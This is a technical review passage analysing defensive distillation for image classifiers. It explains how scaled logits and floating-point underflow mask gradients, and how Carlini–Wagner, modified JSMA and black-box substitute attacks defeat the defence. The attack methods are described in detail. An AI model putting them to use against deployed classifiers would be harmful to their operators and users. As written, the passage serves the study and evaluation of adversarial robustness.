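At T = 1, the student still learns from the teacher's probabilities, but the temperature is never raised. Compared with the undistilled network, the attack succeeded about 5 percentage points less often on MNIST and about 5 points more often on CIFAR-10, so soft labels alone gave almost no protection. It is unclear from these results whether softer labels would have helped, because raising T changes both the labels and the scale of the logits that the student learns. A network trained on ordinary labels at T = 100 and run at T = 1 would have separated the two effects, but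 the table doesn't include one.

Papernot and colleagues also tried another kind of soft label on MNIST, with 0.9 for the correct class and the same small value for every wrong class. The attack still succeeded in 86% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for the best distilled networks. They attributed the difference to the teacher's probabilities, which, unlike the uniform labels, reflect how similar the classes are. But temperature could explain the difference equally well if they trained the network with uniform labels at T = 1, as is usual.

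### Measured robustness and the limits of the attacks

Papernot and colleagues also reported a large increase in robustness, which they defined in terms of the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. They couldn't compute that smallest change, so they used the number of features that JSMA changed instead. They ran JSMA on all 10,000 test images, with nine targets for each.

| Dataset | Features changed, no distillation | Features changed, with distillation |
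|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.55% (about 12) | 14.08% (about 110) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.39% (about 12) | 2.57% (about 79) |

The MNIST figure after distillation is just below the limit of 112 features. Almost every attack on the most resistant MNIST networks failed, so the average depends heavily on how Papernot and colleagues counted failures, which they don't specify. For one average in the JSMA paper, they counted each failed attempt as if it had used the maximum number of changes. If they did the same here, the 14.08% mostly reflects the limit they set on the attack, not the input margin. If they left the failures out, the average covers only a small, unrepresentative set of images.

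They acknowledged that they hadn't tried several attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, genetic algorithms, and an attack that uses the optimiser L-BFGS to search for the smallest successful change. They thought the defence was likely to help against these attacks, but wrote that it could still be vulnerable to them. They were more confident about attackers who know of the defence. They argued that existing attacks are approximately optimal against any network, so it wasn't clear how an attacker could adapt one to a distilled network.

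However, JSMA isn't close to optimal. It never reverses a choice of pixels, and on an undefended MNIST network it changed at least twice as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's search did. Its failure on a distilled network could mean that no adversarial example exists within 112 features, or that some exist and JSMA can't find them.

Results from a second attack also seemed to support the defence. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) applied the fast gradient sign method to the MNIST network with ε = 0.3, creating one adversarial image from each of the 10,000 test images. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of them without distillation, but on fewer than 1.5% after distillation at T = 100. Since this attack alters every pixel and JSMA alters only a few, the result looks like independent confirmation.

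Both attacks took their gradients through the softmax, so they were less independent than they look. In the paper that introduced JSMA, Papernot and colleagues had computed the gradients from the logits, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives that made the choice of pixels less reliable. They switched to the softmax probabilities for the distilled networks, as Carlini and Wagner confirmed with them. Running both versions of JSMA on the same distilled networks would have shown how much the result depended on the switch.

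The measurements were sound. When Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran JSMA on them, its success rate also fell rapidly as the temperature rose. But they disputed that failed attacks showed the networks were robust. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) described a modified JSMA that succeeded against distilled networks, and noted that stopping a suboptimal attack doesn't imply stopping others. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that newer attacks evade the defence. They wrote that it had worked against earlier attacks by destroying the gradients those attacks need, without reducing the model's error.

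## How scaled logits make gradients vanish

Training at a high temperature makes a network's logits many times larger. When the temperature returns to 1, the softmax outputs are so close to 0 or 1 that an attacker's gradients round to zero, even if the decision boundary hasn't moved.

### Why distillation enlarges the logits

During training, the loss depends on the logits z only through z/T. Suppose an ordinary network has logits u. Multiplying its last layer's weights and biases by T gives a network with logits T·u, which has the same loss at temperature T as the ordinary network has at temperature 1. Deployment removes the division by T, but the logits remain T times as large as the ordinary network's. This scaling changes neither the network's decisions nor its distances to the decision boundary.

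Real training only approximates this. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits was 5.8 without distillation and 482 at T = 100, 83 times larger. The standard deviations were 6.4 and 457, so the size of the logits varied greatly from image to image. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) reduced MNIST to two randomly chosen digits and found logits roughly 15 times larger at T = 30.

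Katzir and Elovici also trained a single network at a high temperature, with no teacher, and ran it at T = 1. They report, without giving figures, that it matched full defensive distillation in accuracy and resistance to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2015 experiments did not include this comparison. The result suggests that the high temperature alone is enough to produce the apparent robustness, and that the teacher's probabilities contribute little.

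### Why the Jacobian argument fails

The factor of 1/T in Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian lowers the network's sensitivity only if the logits stay fixed. If they grow to T·u, their rates of change grow by T as well, and the two factors cancel. During training at temperature T, the Jacobian is

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = pᵢ · Σₗ pₗ · (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂uₗ/∂xⱼ)

which is the Jacobian of the ordinary network at T = 1. Training at a high temperature therefore doesn't impose a low sensitivity that the weights could preserve. After the switch to T = 1, the Jacobian becomes

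∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = T · qᵢ · Σₗ qₗ · (∂uᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂uₗ/∂xⱼ)

where the q's are the softmax probabilities of the logits T·u. The factor in front is now T, so the Jacobian can be small only because the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

In the earlier two-class example, the gap was 1, a pixel changed it at a rate of 2, and the leading probability changed at a rate of 0.39. In a distilled network with logits 100 times larger, the gap is 100 and the pixel changes it at a rate of 200. The probability still changes at a rate of 0.39 at T = 100, but at T = 1 the rate is 7 × 10⁻⁴², so the output is almost flat. On the decision boundary, where both probabilities are 0.5, the rate at T = 1 is 50, compared with 0.5 in the ordinary network.

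### The gradient of the cross-entropy

Many attacks use the gradient of the cross-entropy instead of the Jacobian. For an image of class y at T = 1, the loss is

loss = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ) − z_y

Its derivative is pᵢ with respect to the logit of a wrong class i, and p_y − 1 with respect to the logit of the correct class. The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ₓ loss = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ = Σ pᵢ · (∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓz_y)

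Both sums run over the wrong classes, and the second form holds because their probabilities add up to 1 − p_y. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) starts from the same weighted sum. Every weight is the probability of a wrong class, so the gradient is small whenever the network is confident in the correct class.

With two classes, a gap g and a slope s (the L2 norm of the gap's gradient), the size of the loss gradient is s / (1 + exp(g)), or about s · exp(−g) for large gaps. Multiplying the logits by T turns this into

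T · s · exp(−T · g)

The factor T makes the gradient larger, but the exponential soon outweighs it. The first linear classifier in the earlier table had a gap of 4 and a slope of 2, so its gradient has size 0.036. Distillation at T = 100 would ideally give it a gap of 400 and a slope of 200, which leaves the decision boundary 2 units away but shrinks the gradient to 200 · exp(−400), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷². The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The fast gradient sign method then adds ε · sign(0) = 0 to every pixel and returns the original image.

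Taking a small step and recomputing the gradient wouldn't help. On the straight line to the boundary, the gap falls by 200 per unit, and the computed gradient stays at exactly zero until the gap is down to about 103. By then the image has moved 1.5 of the 2 units.

Ordinary networks have the same problem in a milder form. For one objective based on the softmax output, Carlini and Wagner found an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A 32-bit floating-point number can still represent the smaller of these.

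### Rounding and underflow

Rounding makes the computed gradient inaccurate well before it reaches zero. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so the next number after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. With two classes, p_y is 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). Once the gap g passes about 17, exp(−g) is too small to change the denominator, so the computed p_y is exactly 1 and the correct class's term, (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y, becomes zero. The wrong class's probability, about 4 × 10⁻⁸ at that gap, remains nonzero because floating-point numbers keep their relative precision close to zero.

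The computed gradient is then Σ pᵢ · ∇ₓzᵢ. It still includes the terms for raising the wrong classes' logits, but not the term for lowering the correct class's logit. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the gradient so that the difference between the two highest logits is weighted by 1 − p_y, which rounding turns into zero.

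The effect of this rounding depends on the network. In Katzir and Elovici's distilled two-class network, the two logits were close to negatives of each other on the test images. If that remains true when an image changes slightly, the lost term points in the same direction as the surviving one, so rounding halves the gradient but keeps its signs. With ten classes, the two terms can point in different directions, and the gradient may then have the wrong sign at some pixels.

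Underflow occurs when the wrong classes' probabilities are too small to represent. At a gap g of about 87, exp(−g) falls below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number with full precision. Some hardware replaces smaller values with zero, while other hardware stores them with fewer digits until the gap reaches about 103. Beyond that, every term is zero, so multiplying the computed gradient by a large number still gives zero.

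The table gives the thresholds for two classes in three kinds of arithmetic. Yu and Xu report the upper ends of the underflow ranges. The last column is the underflow range divided by 100, which shows the gaps in an ordinary network that correspond to a zero gradient after ideal distillation at T = 100.

| Arithmetic | Gap where the correct class's term vanishes | Gap where the other term vanishes | Equivalent gap in an ordinary network, for T = 100 |
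|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 9.7 to 16.6 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 87 to 103 | 0.87 to 1.03 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 708 to 744 | 7.1 to 7.4 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient therefore vanishes for every image that the ordinary two-class network would classify with more than about 74% confidence.

Switching to 64-bit arithmetic would repair only part of this. The example with a gap of 400 would have a nonzero gradient of 4 × 10⁻¹⁷², which is enough for the fast gradient sign method because it uses only the gradient's signs. An attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient would still fail, because adding 10⁻¹⁷² to a pixel value of 0.5 leaves it at 0.5. The rounding error would also remain, since 400 is far above 36.7. For the image of a 7 with a logit margin of 9.5, distillation at T = 100 would give a margin of about 950, where even 64-bit gradients are zero.

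Yu and Xu isolated the effect of scale experimentally. They ran projected gradient descent for 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 network and, without changing the network, rescaled the logits at every step to hold the gap between the top two at a chosen value. When the gap exceeded the underflow threshold, the attack left every image unchanged, so the measured robust accuracy equalled the ordinary accuracy. The same failure occurred in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, but it began at larger gaps with higher precision. Yu and Xu also examined a defended network with logit margins in the thousands, far beyond the 64-bit limit. They don't attribute every failed attack to floating-point error, since gradient attacks also overestimated the robustness of two other defended networks whose margins were below 10, too small for underflow.

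### Rereading the 2015 gradient measurements

Papernot and colleagues had measured the vanishing gradients themselves and taken them as evidence of robustness. For each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed the mean size of the gradients that an attacker would use:

| Mean gradient size | Images, no distillation | Images, distillation at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 | 7,908 |
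| Above 0.001 | 4,763 | 172 |

The gradient shrinks exponentially as the logit gap grows, so increasing the gap by only 69 divides the gradient by 10³⁰. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" instead concluded that distillation had smoothed the network and reduced its sensitivity by factors of more than 10³⁰.

Larger logits can account for the whole change. A gradient falls below 10⁻⁴⁰ only when the logit gap reaches the nineties, which corresponds to a gap of about 1 in an ordinary network. A network that classifies 81% of the images correctly could plausibly have at least that gap on four-fifths of them. Papernot and colleagues also used 32-bit arithmetic, in which 10⁻⁴⁰ is below the smallest number with full precision, so the lowest bin would include every image whose gradient had underflowed to zero. Multiplying an undefended network's last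 layer by 100 should produce a similar table without making any image harder to attack.

In their 2017 paper, Papernot and McDaniel acknowledged "numerical instabilities" in the original method. Their revised version estimates uncertainty from logits instead of high-temperature probabilities and keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

### Why the early attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner went through the existing attacks and looked for the reason that each one failed on distilled networks.

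The L-BFGS attack minimises the squared size of the change to the input plus the cross-entropy of the target class. On distilled networks, the gradient was zero and the attack stopped. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner either replaced the cross-entropy with an objective based on the logits or divided the logits by T before the softmax.

The gradient of the target's cross-entropy, −log pₜ, should not be zero when pₜ is tiny. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is pₜ − 1, which is then almost −1. A program that works directly from the logits computes this correctly, but one that computes pₜ first may round it to zero before taking the logarithm. If the program then replaces that zero with a small constant to keep the logarithm finite, the gradient vanishes. The same attack can therefore succeed or fail depending on how the program computes the loss.

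Carlini and Wagner say DeepFool fails because the gradients of the softmax output are zero. DeepFool estimates distance by dividing by the slope of the gap between two outputs, so it can't produce a usable estimate when that slope is zero.

The 2015 experiments used the version of JSMA that works on probabilities. It stops when all the derivatives are zero, because no pair of pixels then meets its conditions. Katzir and Elovici attribute this to the part of JSMA that lowers the correct class's probability. But the derivative of the target class's probability also vanishes, because one of its factors is that probability, which is tiny.

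JSMA on logits doesn't have this problem, since its gradients bypass the softmax, yet Carlini and Wagner found that it also failed. In their earlier short paper, they had attributed this failure to JSMA summing the logits of all non-target classes with equal weight. If a logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, but JSMA counts the rise as heavily as an equal change in the leading class. It will reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if that pixel also raises the least likely class's logit by 15.

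Carlini and Wagner's argument that larger logits magnify this flaw can't be the full explanation. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies all of JSMA's sums by 100, which changes neither their signs nor which pair of pixels scores highest, so JSMA on logits would pick the same pixels on an exactly rescaled network. The distilled network must therefore have differed from the ordinary one in more than scale. One possible cause is the soft labels, which give every wrong class its own target and so may change how the logits of unlikely classes respond to each pixel.

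### The fast gradient sign puzzle

The fast gradient sign method also failed at first because the gradients were zero. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing the logits by T, as they had for L-BFGS, but reported that distillation remained effective. They wrote, "We are unable to explain this phenomenon". They gave no success rates, and the 2016 report they cited, by Papernot and McDaniel, doesn't mention dividing the logits.

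The distilled networks were still vulnerable to changes of this kind. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes fast gradient sign attacks on networks distilled at T = 5, 10 and 100. The attack failed when it used the distilled network's own gradients, but it succeeded at every temperature when it used those of an undistilled substitute. The paper suggests that distillation reduces the gradients only close to the training points. The cross-entropy gradient formula gives a simpler explanation, which Katzir and Elovici also favour. The gradient vanishes wherever the network is confident in the correct class, whether or not a training point is nearby.

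The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks partly explains the puzzle. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) attacked networks distilled at T = 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a set of letters in different fonts, the untargeted gradients usually underflowed and the attack left the images unchanged. With a targeted version, the gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others. Katzir and Elovici showed the same contrast on their two-digit network at T = 30 by plotting the logits before and after each attack.

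They explained it with the derivatives of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits. In an untargeted attack, the derivative for the correct class is p_y − 1, which tends to 0 as the logits grow. In a targeted attack, the derivative for the target class is p_t − 1, which tends to −1. They concluded that distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and inherently unsuitable against targeted ones.

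The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion about untargeted attacks holds only for a particular way of computing the derivatives. With two classes, of which class 1 is correct, both attacks move the image along the gradient of z₂ − z₁. The untargeted attack multiplies this gradient by p₂ and the targeted attack by p₁. Both are positive, so with exact arithmetic the two attacks would change every pixel in the same direction and produce the same image. They differ in practice only because the computer rounds p₂ to zero.

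An untargeted attack should therefore also work once its gradients are numerically stable. Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed this for a different defence in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. That defence pushed the outputs of the network's sigmoid units close to their limits of 0 and 1. For 97.9% of the images, every element of the gradient was exactly zero. Making the sigmoids slightly less steep while computing the gradient barely changed their outputs but made the fast gradient sign method highly successful.

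Katzir and Elovici also concluded that a network that blocked targeted attacks would be unable to learn, because training needs the same gradients as the attacks. But a network can keep a strong gradient with respect to its logits and still be robust if small changes to the pixels don't move the logits enough to change which one is largest.

None of this fully explains why Carlini and Wagner's attack still failed after they divided the logits. They defined the fast gradient sign method with a target class, so they were already using the version that later succeeded without any division. A program that took the logarithm of rounded probabilities would explain why their gradients were zero at first, but not the later failure. The attack may have failed partly because a single step often misses a chosen class. On their undistilled MNIST network, the method reached a randomly chosen target in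 only 42% of cases and never reached the hardest one, so many failures on the distilled network would be unsurprising even with accurate gradients. Testing this would require comparing the repaired attack's success rates on both networks, with the same images and targets.

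## The attacks that defeated defensive distillation

In July 2016, eight months after Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner broke it with a small modification of JSMA. In August they published a stronger attack that works directly on the logits. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network also often fool a distilled one, so an attacker may not need the distilled network's gradients.

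### Dividing the logits by the temperature

JSMA had failed because its softmax gradients vanished at T = 1. Carlini and Wagner restored the gradients by computing them from softened probabilities:

p̂ = softmax(z / T)

The attack used p̂ only to choose which pixels to change, and the network under attack still ran at T = 1. If distillation only multiplied the logits by T, dividing them by T would recover an ordinary network exactly.

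They also simplified the choice of pixels. The original JSMA scores each pair of pixels by multiplying two effects, the rise in the target's output and the fall in all the others. Carlini and Wagner added the effects instead, and found that they could then consider one pixel at a time without losing accuracy:

score of pixel j = 2 · ∂p̂ₜ/∂xⱼ − Σᵢ ∂p̂ᵢ/∂xⱼ

Here t is the target class and the sum runs over all ten classes. Because the ten probabilities add up to 1, the sum is zero, and the rule amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Unlikely classes hardly affect this score, but they could distort the pixel choice in the version of JSMA that uses logits. By their count, searching single pixels instead of pairs also cut the computation per step by a factor of 768.

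On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack reached the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. The original JSMA had succeeded in only 0.45% of attempts at that temperature. The modified attack also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100.

On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded in only 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. The attack therefore worked better on the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison isn't entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. An ordinary network's softmax is often nearly saturated too, so softening its outputs might also have improved the attack there. Carlini and Wagner released the code for training both networks and running the attack as *Defensive Distillation Attack Code*.

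### An attack on the logits

The modified JSMA needs a suitable value of T, and it still never reverses a choice of pixel, so it gives only a loose upper bound on the input margin. The attack that Carlini and Wagner published in August doesn't use the softmax. To move an image x into class t with a small L2 change δ, it minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

with

f(x′) = max( max zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ )

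The inner maximum covers every class except t, and the attacker sets the constants c and κ. The earlier image of a 7 has a logit of 14 for the 7 and 4.5 for the 9. If the target is 9, f starts at 9.5 and falls to zero when the logit for the 9 equals the highest logit among the other classes. With κ = 0, f then stays at zero, so the optimiser can only reduce the size of the change, and the image settles close to the decision boundary. With κ = 20, f keeps falling until the logit for the 9 is 20 higher than every other logit. This takes a larger change, but the network then misclassifies the image with high confidence.

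The gradient of f is the difference between two logit gradients. It contains no probabilities that could round to zero, so on a distilled network it is large where the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the change. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimiser moves directly towards the target class and ends up further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the distances were larger above 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

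This search also absorbs any rescaling of the logits. Suppose someone multiplies all the logits by s. With κ = 0, f becomes s · f, and the attacker minimises

‖δ‖² + c · s · f(x + δ)

This is the original problem with c · s in place of c, so an attacker who uses c/s on the rescaled network solves the same problem and gets the same adversarial examples. If the logits are 100 times larger, the useful range of c shifts from 0.1–1 to 0.001–0.01, and the search finds it even if the attacker doesn't know T.

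The search must include small enough values of c. Carlini and Wagner's attacks for the L0 and L∞ norms start with c at about 10⁻⁴ and double it until they succeed. That starting value is low enough for logits 100 times larger, but probably not for logits a million times larger. Later attacks avoid this problem by using scale-invariant losses. The search also doesn't compensate for larger logits when κ is above zero, because κ is itself a difference between logits. Setting κ to 20 on a network with logits 100 times larger is equivalent to setting it to 0.2 on the ordinary network.

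No single value of c works throughout the search when the objective uses softmax outputs, because the gradient of such an objective can be hundreds of thousands of times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image. A value large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner saw this effect even without distillation. On an ordinary MNIST network, an attack that minimised the gap between softmax outputs reached a random target in 44% of attempts, but it succeeded every time when it used the gap between logits. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9, so one value of c works for the whole path.

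The attacks for the other norms build on the L2 attack. For L0, Carlini and Wagner run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel whose change contributes least to lowering f, and repeat until the attack fails with the remaining pixels. For L∞, they replace the size of the change with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes fit below it. Penalising only the largest change had worked badly, because the optimiser kept reducing one pixel's change while increasing another's. All three attacks round the result to the 256 brightness levels an image file can store, and must still succeed after rounding.

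### Distances with and without distillation

Carlini and Wagner distilled an MNIST and a CIFAR-10 network at T = 100 and ran the three attacks on them. Every attack succeeded on every image. The table gives the average distances, first for the wrong class that needed the least change and then for a wrong class chosen at random.

| Dataset and norm | Easiest class, ordinary | Easiest class, distilled | Random class, ordinary | Random class, distilled |
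|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.7 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The value of 0.002 is probably a misprint. A single brightness level is 1/255, or 0.0039, and only about a fifth of the images need no change because the network already misclassifies them.

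Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST, where the distances grew by 8% to 25% while the logits grew about 83-fold. It understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance to a random class rose by about 80% and the distance to the easiest class roughly doubled. But the distances were still tiny: an L2 change of 0.60 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values alters each by about 0.011, or less than three brightness levels out of 255. Carlini and Wagner reported that people couldn't see the difference in their CIFAR-10 examples.

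These distances are upper bounds, so they could have grown because the attack searched less well on distilled networks. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, provide a check with an attack that uses only the predicted class, so the scale of the logits can't affect it. Their Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network assigns to a wrong class. It then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps a step only if the image remains misclassified.

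Brendel and colleagues used the same architectures and training procedure as Carlini and Wagner, and attacked 1,000 images from each dataset. They reported the median squared change per pixel value. Converted to L2 distance, the median rose with distillation from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase of about 50% suggests that distillation moved the decision boundary somewhat further from the images, though by less than Carlini and Wagner's averages imply. The fast gradient sign method failed on both distilled networks.

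Adversarial examples exist whichever attack someone runs, so defensive distillation helps only against attackers who don't try another method. Some later work still treats it as partial protection. Sarkar (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describes it as useful against the fast gradient sign method but less effective against Carlini and Wagner's attack.

### The effect of temperature

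On MNIST networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 100, Carlini and Wagner found a correlation of only −0.05 between the temperature and the average L2 distance to an adversarial example for a random target class. If higher temperatures made networks more robust, this distance should have increased with temperature.

In *EAD*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) repeated the measurement at eleven temperatures on both datasets, using 1,000 correctly classified images from each. The table lists some of their distances for Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, again with random targets, alongside the JSMA success rates from 2015.

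| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | L2 distance, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 | L2 distance, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 1.97 | 87.89% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 91% | 1.94 | 92.78% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 6.78% | 2.18 | 47.56% | 0.45 |
| 20 | 1.34% | 2.11 | 18.23% | 0.53 |
| 50 | 1.45% | 2.11 | 6.23% | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.45% | 2.30 | 5.11% | 0.61 |

On MNIST, the average distances Chen and colleagues reported rise and fall with no steady trend as the temperature increases. At T = 70 the average was 1.96, almost the same as without distillation. The correlation between temperature and average distance is about 0.46 across the eleven temperatures, but with so few networks it could easily be chance. JSMA's success rate fell from 91% to 0.45%, while the average distance never rose more than 19% above its value at T = 1. The distance therefore can't explain the fall,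 but the size of the logits can, because it grows roughly in proportion to the temperature.

On CIFAR-10 the distance did rise with temperature, by about 70% between T = 1 and T = 100. The correlation was 0.85, and most of the increase came by T = 20. Carlini and Wagner's correlation of −0.05 therefore doesn't hold for every dataset. Distillation at T = 1 left the distance slightly below that of the ordinary network, so the teacher's soft labels alone don't account for the increase.

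One possible cause is overfitting. Carlini and Wagner's ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of its validation images, so softer labels could change what it learned more than they could on MNIST. Another is that dividing the logits by T in the loss also divides the loss's gradient with respect to them, which slows early training. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. The distance increased modestly as the temperature rose a hundredfold, and Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded on practically every image.

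Chen and colleagues' own attack adds an L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's objective, so it favours changes with a small total size. It also broke the distilled networks at every temperature. The average L1 distance for the version that minimises it most strictly rose from 14.1 without distillation to 18.4 at T = 100 on MNIST, and from 6.1 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10.

### Adversarial examples from another network

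An adversarial example for one network often fools another network trained on the same task. Carlini and Wagner argued that a successful defence must prevent this. Otherwise, an attacker can create adversarial images using an undefended network, where the gradients are normal, and use them against the defended one.

With κ = 0, an adversarial example lies just across the first network's decision boundary. The second network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the image may still be on the correct side of it. Raising κ pushes the image further across the first boundary and makes it more likely to cross the second. κ sets the required lead in the first network's logits, so the large logits of a distilled target don't matter.

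Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose roughly linearly with κ and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. When they distilled the second network at T = 100, the share also approached 100%, but only at κ = 40. The distilled network's boundary may have been a little further from the images, or just less similar to the first network's.

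Chen and colleagues repeated the test with targeted attacks on a network distilled at T = 100. The table shows how often the distilled network classified examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack as the target class. The last column gives the average distance of the successful examples with a random target.

| κ | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | L2 distance, random class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
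| 0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 1.03 |
| 20 | 92.9% | 44.4% | 2.4% | 3.32 |
| 40 | 100% | 87.4% | 21% | 4.98 |
| 60 | 100% | 67.9% | 0% | 6.40 |

Transfer to a random class peaked at κ = 40. Beyond that, the optimiser increasingly failed to find images with a logit margin that large, even on the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues' attack with the L1 penalty did better, with a transfer rate of 98.6% at κ = 50.

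Transferred examples prove that a distilled network is vulnerable, but they measure its input margin poorly. At κ = 40, the successful ones had an average L2 distance of 4.98, more than twice the 2.30 that the direct attack needed at T = 100. A change of nearly 5 may also begin to alter the digit itself. Papernot and McDaniel inspected MNIST examples and found that beyond an L2 distance of 5, parts of the original digit started to disappear or the outline of another digit became visible.

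An attacker doesn't need the defender's training data either. Papernot and McDaniel co-wrote *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, in which the attacker sees only the class that the target network predicts. The attacker sends the target a small set of images, 150 in some experiments, and trains a substitute network on the labels it returns. The attacker then uses the substitute's gradients to create new images that help locate the target's decision boundary, sends them to the target for labeling, and retrains the substitute. Each round doubles the number of images.

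After a few rounds, the substitute resembles the target closely enough that adversarial examples made for the substitute can also fool the target. With 800 queries and changes of 0.3 per pixel, this method fooled a digit classifier hosted by Amazon on 96.19% of images and one hosted by Google on 88.94%. Neither company offered defensive distillation, so the researchers trained the distilled targets themselves.

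The 2016 survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* uses the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. These defences hide the directions in which the model is sensitive, but an attacker can find those directions using another model. The survey concludes that adversarial examples transferred from another model can evade any defence that disrupts the search for them without correcting the model's underlying errors.

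Comparing direct and transferred attacks can reveal masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* gives an example from adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples as well as ordinary images. When the attacker used changes of 0.3 per pixel against a network trained on changes of 0.15, the fast gradient sign method fooled the network in 10.12% of cases using the network's own gradients, but in 38.54% using a substitute network's. An attacker who has the real gradients should do at least as well as one who must guess them, so the reversal shows that the network's own gradients were misleading. For a network trained on changes of 0.3, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, and the reversal almost disappeared.

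### The 2017 extension

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel set out to fix both the masked gradients and the transfer of adversarial examples from undefended networks. Their revised method still has two training stages:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels at T = 1.
2. Run each training image through it 20 times with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units, and measure how much the logits vary between runs.
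3. Give each image a new label that divides the probability between its correct class and an extra "outlier" class.
4. Train the second network on the new labels, also at T = 1.

If σ(x) is the variance of the logits for image x, the label in step 3 gives the outlier class a probability of

α · σ(x) / max σ

and the correct class the rest. The maximum is over the training images, and α was 0.9 in the main experiments. An image with half the maximum variance gets 0.45 for the outlier class and 0.55 for its correct class. The second network should thus learn to answer "outlier" for images unlike those it trained on, including adversarial ones. Multiplying the first network's logits by a constant has no effect on these labels, because it changes σ(x) and the maximum by the same factor.

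Papernot and McDaniel also added a small penalty to the training loss, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest wrong one. The published formula has no effect unless a wrong class leads by more than 40, and then it rewards a larger lead, so its signs are probably wrong. If the intended penalty mirrors Carlini and Wagner's objective, it would reward the network for giving the correct class a lead of up to 40. That would again enlarge the logit margin to a level where rounding affects 32-bit gradients.

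In tests on MNIST with a small convolutional network, the defended network classified 97.28% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.41% for an undefended one, and labeled fewer than 1% of ordinary images as outliers. Between 90.8% and 96% of adversarial examples succeeded against the undefended network, depending on the attack. The defended network correctly classified or labeled as outliers a large fraction of the fast gradient and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an L2 norm below 4.

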